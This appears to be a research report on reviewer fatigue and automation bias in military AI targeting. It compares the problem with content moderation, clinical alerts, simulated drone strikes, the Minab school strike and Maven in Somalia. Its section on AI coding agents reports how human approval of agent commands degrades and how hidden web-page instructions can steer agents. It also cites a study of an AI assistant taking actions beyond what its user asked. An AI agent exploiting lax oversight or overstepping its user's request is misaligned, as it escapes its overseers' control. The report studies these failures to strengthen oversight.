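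In the helpline data, changes in who calls at what hour could also be mistaken for a substantial fatigue effect. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers around eight in the morning, 19.3% around six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. Different people call at different hours, partly because ordinary clinics are closed at night. Among nurses answering calls at about the same time, the differences were small and inconsistent. Strike nominations could also vary with the time of day, for example if drones collect clearer images in daylight.

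Publication bias probably adds to the difference. Journals tend to prefer striking results, and a hospital that finds no change over the day has little to report. Baumeister argues that luck cannot explain the hundreds of positive results on ego depletion because it would have produced as many results in the opposite direction, but this assumes that researchers and journals did not discard the opposite results. The correction that reduced the laboratory effect from 0.62 to nearly zero suggests that such selection was substantial. Nobody has made a comparable correction for the field studies. Choudhury and Saravanan mention the Swedish result in their introduction but do not include it among the 23 studies on which they base their account of decision fatigue.

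Some of the disagreement disappears when the effects are put on the same scale. The rise in antibiotic prescribing in Australia corresponds to a d of about 0.05, the same as the estimate for urgency at the end of a Swedish shift. The falls in statins and osteoporosis drugs are larger, at about 0.13 and 0.16, but booked appointments would affect those drugs most. Both studies are therefore compatible with a small effect of a day's decisions, but an effect as large as the original parole figures is very unlikely in work like this.

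### Night work and lost sleep

These studies offer little evidence about reviewers who have slept badly for a week. Andersson and colleagues compared nurses at nearly the same time of day to keep sleepiness from distorting the results, so they did not test its effect. They compared shifts in the afternoon. The helpline also runs at night, but mostly with separate, regular night staff who work ten-hour shifts.

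The studies of Australian and Israeli doctors and of financial analysts looked for changes within a working day, so they do not show whether judgment gets worse over several weeks. Lost sleep can build up from one day to the next, and a half-hour break that restores someone's concentration at noon may do little for a person on a fifth consecutive night shift. Even if nurses judge as well after six hours as after one, reviewers might judge worse in the fifth week of an air campaign than in the first.

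## Content moderation and other queues of machine flags

Content moderators, clinicians who receive automatic alerts and programmers who approve AI agents' commands work through cases selected by software, as reviewers of machine-nominated targets do, unlike nurses seeing patients or judges hearing prisoners' cases. The most worrying result comes from a 2026 experiment on approving agents' commands, in which 86% of testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Approval was more common among testers who had already answered dozens of prompts.

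### How a moderation queue works

On a large social media platform, a classifier scores posts by how likely they are to break the rules. The software removes some automatically and passes others to a moderator, who removes or keeps each one. Someone later rechecks a sample of the decisions, and users can appeal removals. Removing a flagged post corresponds to approving a nomination, because the moderator accepts what the software proposed, and keeping it corresponds to rejecting one.

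The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a record of each restriction in a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records, which eight platforms had filed for the second half of 2025.

The records don't reliably show how much of the work people do. TikTok marked 91% of its actions as fully automated. X marked practically all of its actions as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible because X took them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, yet their own reports described extensive automation. For rule violations that TikTok acted on without a complaint, the database lists 169 million actions, but the company's report lists 259 million. A military log that records a human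 approval for every strike could be just as unreliable about what the human did.

Removal counts are also a poor guide to workload. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in those six months, and its software handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. That leaves about 7 million removals involving a person. The staffing figures in Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) imply about 3,700 moderators at the time, or around 15 removals per moderator per working day. Their workload was presumably much larger, because moderators also review posts they leave up. Strike counts likewise omit targets that were reviewed but not struck. None of these figures show how long a moderator spends on a post, what daily quota they have, or whether their decisions get worse during a shift.

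TikTok reports that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct. If that holds for all of its automated removals, the software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months. Across the eight platforms, the share of software-flagged posts that broke the rules ranged from 86% for user content on YouTube to 99.8% on X. These figures are the companies' own measurements of their software, not of their moderators.

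If platforms automate decisions on the highest-confidence cases, the error rate is probably higher among the posts left for moderators. Targeting programs officially send every case to a reviewer, so their reviewers see the easy ones too.

TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of that year. High accuracy doesn't necessarily mean careful review, because a reviewer who approved everything in a queue with 2% errors would still be 98% accurate.

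### Errors that surface on appeal

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission. Users can also take disputes to an independent body. Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

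Appeals can expose errors both in removing posts and in leaving them up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers both kinds of dispute. Courthouse News reports that the centre overturned platforms' refusals to take down reported hate speech in 70% of more than 1,400 cases.

These rates can't be applied to moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and software made many of the original decisions. Still, 30% of 165 million is about 50 million reversals, and most of those mistakes would probably have gone unnoticed if nobody had objected. A person whom software wrongly nominates as a target usually has no chance to object, so a low number of reported false approvals is weak evidence that a military makes few of them.

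### Labels that depend on earlier items

Moderators often have to judge matters of degree, such as whether a remark is hateful or merely rude, and so do people who label text for research. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective each text was. One annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones lower than they otherwise might have.

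This looks like contrast, though it is only one person's impression. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so contrast could also explain some of the disagreement between them. If two reviewers disagree about a nomination because they had just seen different files, a commander may wrongly conclude that the evidence is ambiguous. The Estonian paper cites reports of similar order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

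Companies and researchers who build search engines need someone to grade how relevant each document is to a query. Threshold priming occurs when the documents already seen in a batch shift the grades of later ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a test for this effect in a language model. The model grades the same moderately relevant documents in two batches, one that opens with irrelevant documents and one that opens with highly relevant ones. Any difference in how it grades these shared documents must come from the opening documents or from random variation in the model's answers.

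A follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), tries to reduce the bias by giving the model a personality. If a military used a language model to check many nominations in one batch, order effects could therefore enter before any person saw the files. Giving the model each file separately, with no memory of the others, would remove this problem, but a human reviewer can't be made to forget earlier files.

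### Warnings that clinicians dismiss

Electronic health records warn clinicians about dangerous drug combinations and remind them of overdue tests and vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a term people use for two different things. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

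Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

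There was little sign that clinicians stopped noticing familiar alerts. Acceptance of six new reminders did not show the expected decline in the months after their introduction. In an earlier study, the response rate to alerts about clinical trials did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

The results for drug alerts are weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had almost no room to fall. The estimated effect of repetition was similar to that for reminders, but it was not reliable once the researchers controlled for other factors.

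These are all comparisons between clinicians. A clinician who gets five reminders per visit may have sicker patients and less time for each than one who gets two, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. The study therefore does not show that a clinician pays less attention to the fifth alert than to the first. Ignoring a repeated alert may also be sensible if the clinician has already dealt with the problem.

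Evidence from hospitals is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment. One described a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status that appeared when they had opened the chart for something else.

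Alert fatigue is a better guide to how reviewers will treat warnings on the targeting screen than to how they will treat nominations, because a clinician who dismisses an alert rejects the software's suggestion, whereas a reviewer who approves a nomination accepts it. In a dense city, for example, a warning that a building is close to a school might appear on most nominations, and reviewers could get used to clicking past it.

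If the software nominates a man again a week after a reviewer rejected him, the reviewer might repeat the old verdict without noticing new evidence. They might also treat the second nomination itself as evidence, even if nothing in the file has changed.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Before an action that could do harm, such as deleting files, the agent may stop and ask the programmer to review the command and approve or reject it. Approving lets the work continue, so programmers under pressure to get things done have a reason to approve.

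Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to disagree with it.

Anthropic tested whether people were reading the prompts by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replacing the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

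The company published these results to justify having software check commands instead of people, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. The company does not explain in the article how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If the timing was not random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

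Even if the decline is real, it could reflect lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. Suppose testers began by rejecting 3% of harmless prompts, roughly how often ordinary users reject prompts of any kind. In the two-curve model, catching 17% of dangerous commands then implies a d′ of 0.93 and a criterion of 1.88. The table shows two ways the catch rate could have fallen to 5%.

| Stage and explanation | d′ | Criterion | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked |
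|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 0.93 | 1.88 | 17% | 3% |
| After 50 prompts, if sensitivity fell | 0.24 | 1.88 | 5% | 3% |
| After 50 prompts, if the criterion rose | 0.93 | 2.57 | 5% | 0.5% |

The article does not report the share of harmless prompts that testers blocked. That figure would help distinguish between these explanations, so anyone who repeats the test with strike reviewers should record it.

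People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no professional software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day in which it took 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action individually stopped about 60% of these seven.

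The tasks were too different to compare directly with Anthropic's test, but the gap fits what is known about rare targets. More than a third of Yan's cases were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. Yan's participants also had only 18 decisions to make.

Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful. Yan had another group decide in advance, for each of four kinds of action, whether the assistant could always take it, could never take it or had to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet let through 60% of the actions that went too far, mostly by approving them when asked. A targeting unit that sends its reviewers fewer nominations cannot assume they will examine each one more closely.

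### Experience, stakes and unclear prompts

Experienced users of an AI coding agent approve fewer of its actions one by one. The Decoder describes a February 2026 study by Anthropic in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more to begin with. A strike reviewer cannot rely on intervening later, because there may be only minutes between approval and impact.

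People who carefully check one part of an agent's work can still be careless about another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

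Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review more closely. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

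The survey relied on self-reports and its sample was not representative, but it is still some evidence against the idea that reviewers will read every file because lives depend on it. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without scrutiny. The equivalent for a nomination might be a display of what has changed since someone last checked the file.

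Sometimes a prompt gives the reviewer too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a set-up script can look routine even when the script contains something destructive. A nomination that shows a name and a score but not the underlying intelligence has the same defect.

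For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. The same caution applies to a military that trains its targeting software on past approvals. If reviewers approved some nominations without reading them, the software would learn to produce more like them.

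Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. This could be valuable in targeting. A reviewer who discovers that a map is out of date should be able to hold every nomination that depends on it, rather than reject one site and hope colleagues notice the others.

### How closely these queues resemble targeting

In all of these queues, software selects the cases, and people face many of them under pressure to get on with other work. What happens after a mistake varies much more from queue to queue.

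| | Flagged post | Clinical alert | Agent's command | Target nomination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict that takes least effort | Depends on the platform's screen | Dismiss the alert | Approve | Approve, if that takes one click |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually, by restoring or removing the post | Sometimes | Sometimes, from a backup | Not after the strike |
| Who is likely to notice it? | The user | The patient or another clinician | The programmer | Possibly nobody |

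A programmer who approves a bad command may lose a day's work and remember it, but strike reviewers rarely get such feedback. Most reviewers would presumably take more care over a person's life than a paid tester would over a command in a practice environment. The 5% catch rate is therefore a poor predictor of how strike reviewers would perform, but the decline that led to it is a good reason to test them.

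Adversaries also complicate the comparison. Users reword posts to get past a filter, and hidden instructions in a web page can steer a coding agent. Fighters can likewise swap phones or leave false traces pointing to someone else. Reviewers then have to catch errors that an opponent designed to look normal. Secrecy makes this harder for strike reviewers, who may lack clearance to see where a piece of intelligence came from, whereas a programmer can look up an unfamiliar command or ask a colleague.

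Moderators also see violent images day after day, as some strike reviewers do. This could numb or distress them, and studies of clinical reminders and coding prompts can't be used to predict how that would affect their verdicts.

Anthropic's test design is probably more useful to a military than any of the percentages. A military can plant one obvious error in an otherwise ordinary session to check whether a reviewer is reading the files at all, and place it at random to check whether reviewers stop reading as the session goes on. The alert studies support a more modest change, removing repeated or irrelevant warnings before they crowd out the important ones. The moderation data that platforms publish under the EU rules offer little help with order effects, but the reversals on appeal are a strong argument for having someone look for false approvals on behalf of people who cannot appeal.

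## Evidence from military crews and simulated strike decisions

The evidence closest to targeting comes from simulated strikes, drone crews and investigations of real attacks. People in the simulations often changed a correct answer because a machine disagreed, and in a real war outdated intelligence passed several human checks. But none of this evidence isolates the effect of a nomination's place in the queue or of a reviewer's hours on duty.

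### Random advice in a simulated drone war

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether to fire missiles after hearing a robot's opinion. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Every photograph carried a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After the robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire.

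The robot's advice was uninformative because it disagreed with half of each participant's answers in a fixed order, whether or not the participant was right. The first experiment tested 135 students, and the second tested 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
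| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot agreed in the other half of the trials, so the students' accuracy over the whole task fell less, to about 63%. The figures imply that when the robot disagreed, the students abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers but about 53% of their correct ones. The online group's accuracy of 41.3% is harder to explain. If the robot disagreed equally often with right and wrong answers, a switching rate of 67.3% should have left accuracy at about 45%, or higher if people switched more readily when they were wrong, as the paper reports they did.

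The robot's human appearance and manner made little difference. When a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box, which is closer to a targeting screen, participants still changed 65% of the answers it contradicted.

Participants were less likely to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". This is mildly reassuring, because a nomination is always advice to strike. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the software's advice. A measure of this kind reduced overreliance in a study of meal planning. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still switched. Asking strike reviewers for a verdict before showing them the software's score may therefore do little when the evidence leaves them unsure.

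Participants never learned whether they had been right, and most strike reviewers are in a similar position. The researchers acknowledge that the task was otherwise very different from strike review. It tested memory for symbols, and the participants had no military expertise.

The published analysis does not include trial number, so it does not show whether people relied on the robot more by the twelfth trial than at the start. The data are public, but the fixed order of agreement and disagreement would make a trend hard to interpret, because a late change could come from a growing habit of deferring or from the run of advice just before it. Twelve trials are also too few to study fatigue.

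The same data could support a better test of alternation. The photographs came in random order, and participants gave their first answer before the robot commented on it. An analyst could therefore test whether people who had just answered "enemy" were less likely to do so again, controlling for the symbol actually shown. The two experiments provide about 6,100 pairs of consecutive answers, enough to detect an effect of about four percentage points. Chen and colleagues found a 3.3-point effect in their main group of asylum decisions, so a null result would rule out only effects somewhat larger than theirs.

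People describe themselves as much more sceptical of machines than Holbrook's participants were. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted that the robot understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following it blindly. The difference may be partly because people can have firm views about a moral dilemma but not about a symbol they saw for less than a second. People's written accounts of advice may also be a poor guide to its influence, just as the Israeli parole boards' impressions of case order seem to have been unreliable.

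### Burnout and pressure

Drone crews have a reputation for exhaustion. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, writes that under President Obama the US Air Force struggled to train drone pilots as fast as existing ones burned out. The Air Force offered pilots retention bonuses of $35,000 a year.

Burnout on this scale suggests that the work wears people down over months or years, but it does not measure their accuracy. An exhausted crew might approve a doubtful strike to get it over with, or hold back because nobody feels sure. Comparing new crews with veterans would not settle the question, since the people most affected may already have left. The work also differs from reviewing nominations, since a crew may watch one house for hours.

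Acute pressure is a different problem from fatigue. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which had no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 passengers. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel who were within range of enemy aircraft. The disaster illustrates the danger of rushed decisions under threat, but it did not follow a long series of similar decisions.

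A military could measure fatigue directly by giving crews simulated cases with known answers at different points in day and night shifts, and recording false approvals and false rejections separately.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites a Bloomberg investigation that counted at least 123 children killed. The Associated Press called it the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*).

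The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base that US forces were attacking. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base had probably been on a target list the military compiled over decades with scrutiny from its lawyers. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, and Iranian business listings included it. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new images. If this account is right, the original error was human, and the base may not have been nominated by a machine.

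Later reports describe failures closer to the strike. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays the account of three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency", although the targeting platform had built-in alerts. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports in its headline that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. The Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's review, also lists staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as causes.

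These accounts are compatible, since analysts could have failed to update a record and officers preparing thousands of strikes could then have assumed that the software had checked it. The dispute is over which failure mattered most. The New York Times (2026) reported early on that the strike probably reflected a common human error in war. "Overreliance on AI" is vague, because it could mean that reviewers trusted a false result or that people skipped a check they believed the software had done.

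Even a well-rested reviewer could hardly have caught this error from the outdated file alone, but the alerts could have supplied the missing evidence. Judging why officials ignored them requires knowing how many other targets carried the same warning. If thousands did, people may have stopped paying attention, as clinicians do with irrelevant alerts, but ignoring only a few would be much harder to excuse. The reported motive, expediency, suggests that officials deliberately ignored the alerts to save time, rather than missing them because they were tired.

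Weeks of wartime strain cannot explain a mistake on the first day of the war, although long hours during final preparations might have contributed. The public accounts do not establish how long the last reviewer had been working or which targets they had just approved. Even a record showing that the reviewer was in the twelfth hour of a shift would be weak evidence that fatigue caused the mistake, because if half of all reviews took place late in shifts, half of the mistakes would happen then even if fatigue made no difference.

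O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation as of November 26, 2026. According to KEYT, lawmakers say that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April and that CENTCOM has held it since. The findings could show whether reviewers had time to check the site, but not whether there was an order effect, because that requires comparing many decisions made under different conditions.

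### Somalia before and after Maven

There are more cases from Somalia, where the US military introduced early Maven software in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before with the two years after. The table gives its counts, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike they imply.

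| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from additional strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 extra deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were only roughly nine such strikes before Maven and a little over 30 afterwards, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

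The rules for strikes also changed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Under the new directive, forces could kill anyone they deemed a member of the militant group Al Shabaab, whereas previously the person had to threaten the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that strikes needed less coordination between agencies. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven.

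The looser rules took effect about nine months before the software arrived. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would remove much of the effect of the new rules, but it would leave few strikes in the earlier group. It would also remain unclear which of the later strikes had involved Maven. Shabibi notes that this information is classified for strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the military rarely discloses AI's role in a strike anywhere. Newswav's *We want to use it for everything* raises the possibility that the United States does not record it.

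The casualty counts are contested too. In 2019 US Africa Command maintained that it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017, while Amnesty International alleged 14 civilian deaths in five of them (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*). Airwars might overcount by attributing other forces' attacks to the United States. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* raises this concern about the 2023 figures, but it is unclear whether it applies to earlier years.

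Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the data do not show that it increased harm either. They are even less informative about fatigue because they omit rejected cases and the time and order of decisions. Looser rules, worse software or reviewers who approved more readily could all produce the same rise in civilian deaths, so the totals cannot distinguish between these causes.

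A 2019 attack in Syria shows why better detection might not prevent such deaths. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger named Barakat, who described himself and his companions as farm labourers on their way home, lost an arm, and two friends died. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was in it.

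### Does software give reviewers more time?

Military supporters of AI reasonably answer these concerns by saying that people were already overloaded, and that software can do the searching and filing that used to wear them out. In an interview carried by TechYes, the reporter Katrina Manson said that analysts had sometimes examined as little as 4% of the drone video they collected, which was part of the original case for Maven.

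Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March 2026 that AI helped leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster. Albergotti similarly argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the original mistake in the Minab strike, because it can compare far more images and public records than a human team. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against services such as Google Maps.

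Software that gathers information may not give people more time to judge it. Suppose an analyst spends 50 minutes collecting material on a target and 10 minutes judging it. If software cuts the collecting to 5 minutes, the analyst could spend 55 minutes on judgment and still finish one case an hour, or spend 10 minutes on judgment and finish four. Finishing four would bring decisions closer together, which might strengthen the influence of each case on the next, even with the same judgment time per case.

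Palantir's own claims suggest that militaries have used much of the benefit of targeting software to work faster. According to Rudaw, the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in the Iran war. At 40 hours a week, the time spent per target fell from between 50 and 100 hours to about five minutes. Even if that person worked 12-hour days without a day off, each target would get only ten minutes. Other people may have reviewed the targets afterwards, and much of the earlier work was surely drudgery, but the comparison is no evidence that anyone gained time to think.

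Software can also create work if it makes many mistakes. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, falling below 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The current system may be much better, but if it is not, reviewers would spend some of the time it saves them correcting its labels.

A fast campaign can also run short of targets. O'Connor writes that in July 2026 Cooper reportedly told officials in Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". If planners then lowered their standards, reviewers would have faced weaker cases after months of work, which would complicate any test for fatigue over the campaign.

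Even some of AI's supporters doubt that careful human review will happen on its own. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there is a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so developers do not supply them. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for AI tools to lower the risk, and the Pentagon later hired about 166 people for the wider effort. A tool that compares each site with recent images and public maps could help even a tired reviewer find a mistake like the one in Minab, but the warning would help only if someone had the time and authority to stop the strike.

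## Limits on duty time, rotation and batch size

Regulators in other fields limit how long people may watch a screen, how many cases they may judge in a day and how many hours they may work. Limits on working hours have the strongest evidence, because lost sleep reliably impairs people. The evidence for limits on viewing time is weaker, and airport trials suggest that the pace of work matters more than time at the screen. Any of these limits will achieve little in a targeting unit unless it has enough reviewers for the nominations it receives.

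### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

Under the European Commission's 2015 regulation on aviation security, people who screen baggage or cargo by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. They must then spend at least 10 minutes away from images, but can do another job at the checkpoint during that time. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The European Commission (2013) used the same wording for cabin baggage in an amendment, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) did not change it.

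Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the limit did not come from research on X-ray images. An airport security expert told them that it probably came from vigilance research, which began with Mackworth's clock test. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, could not establish the origin of the 30-minute limit that American screeners then had, though people often cited vigilance research as its source.

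Speed and colleagues doubt that this research applies to screeners. In the 42 experiments covered by the 1995 meta-analysis, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, whereas a screener can stop the belt and look again. The 20-minute limit is therefore easier to justify for an analyst watching live drone video than for someone reading files. Field studies of inspectors have had mixed results. One found no decline over four hours of self-paced equipment checks, while another found that people searching for weeds from the air got worse over several hours.

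Buser and colleagues tested longer baggage-screening sessions at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners either to the usual 20-minute sessions or to sessions of up to 60 minutes that they could end early. Their analysis covers 41 people who completed at least eight sessions. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and software added images of fake weapons to some bags. Screeners in the longer sessions spotted 85.5% of these weapons, and those in the 20-minute sessions spotted 85.7%.

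The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Given how much the screeners varied, longer sessions could lower the detection rate by as much as 4.6 percentage points or raise it by as much as 4.2. The longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, so the trial provides little evidence about sessions of a full hour. Because the screeners could stop when they felt tired, the result may not hold for people whose supervisor decides when they stop.

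In the longer sessions, detection clearly fell over time only when the pace was high. When the pace was one standard deviation above average, each additional standard deviation of time on task cut the odds of spotting a fake weapon by about 19%. Buser and colleagues summarise an earlier airport study that found a similar pattern. Among screeners viewing more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

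Other evidence is mixed. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners work through an hour of simulated baggage, with or without breaks, and found no decline in performance in either group. But the *September 2024 publication on remote versus local cabin baggage screening* from CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, describes a field study in which detection declined over time both at the checkpoint and in remote rooms. The decline was steeper under high load.

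Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. Fifteen of the screeners who tried the longer sessions answered a survey, and on average they found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes and considered 32 minutes ideal. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, pace, date and hour of the day combined. A targeting unit might therefore gain more from finding out which reviewers miss errors than from choosing between 20-minute and 40-minute sessions.

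Forced breaks may also have a drawback, since mammogram readers raise more false alarms after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues criticise regulators for applying laboratory findings to clinics, but they also warn against assuming their own results hold for other tasks.

### A hundred slides a day

In the United States, federal regulations published in the eCFR allow a person who examines cervical smears for abnormal cells to read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory. The 100 slides must take at least eight hours, and someone who spends only four hours on slides may examine 50. The maximum rate is therefore 12.5 slides an hour, or an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

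The rule forbids laboratories to use 100 slides as a performance target. A supervisor must set a limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking some of that person's work, and reassess it at least every six months. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), on New York State laboratory standards, has a stricter ceiling of 80 gynecologic slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least six minutes per slide.

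In 1988, Congress ordered a national limit on the number of slides a technician could read, after newspapers reported that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide and let them rush. The limit was a response to careless work, not to experimental evidence that 100 slides are safe and 120 are not. In a comment to federal advisers, ASCT (2012), an association of American cytology professionals, pointed out that the rule predated automated screening and asked for a comprehensive study.

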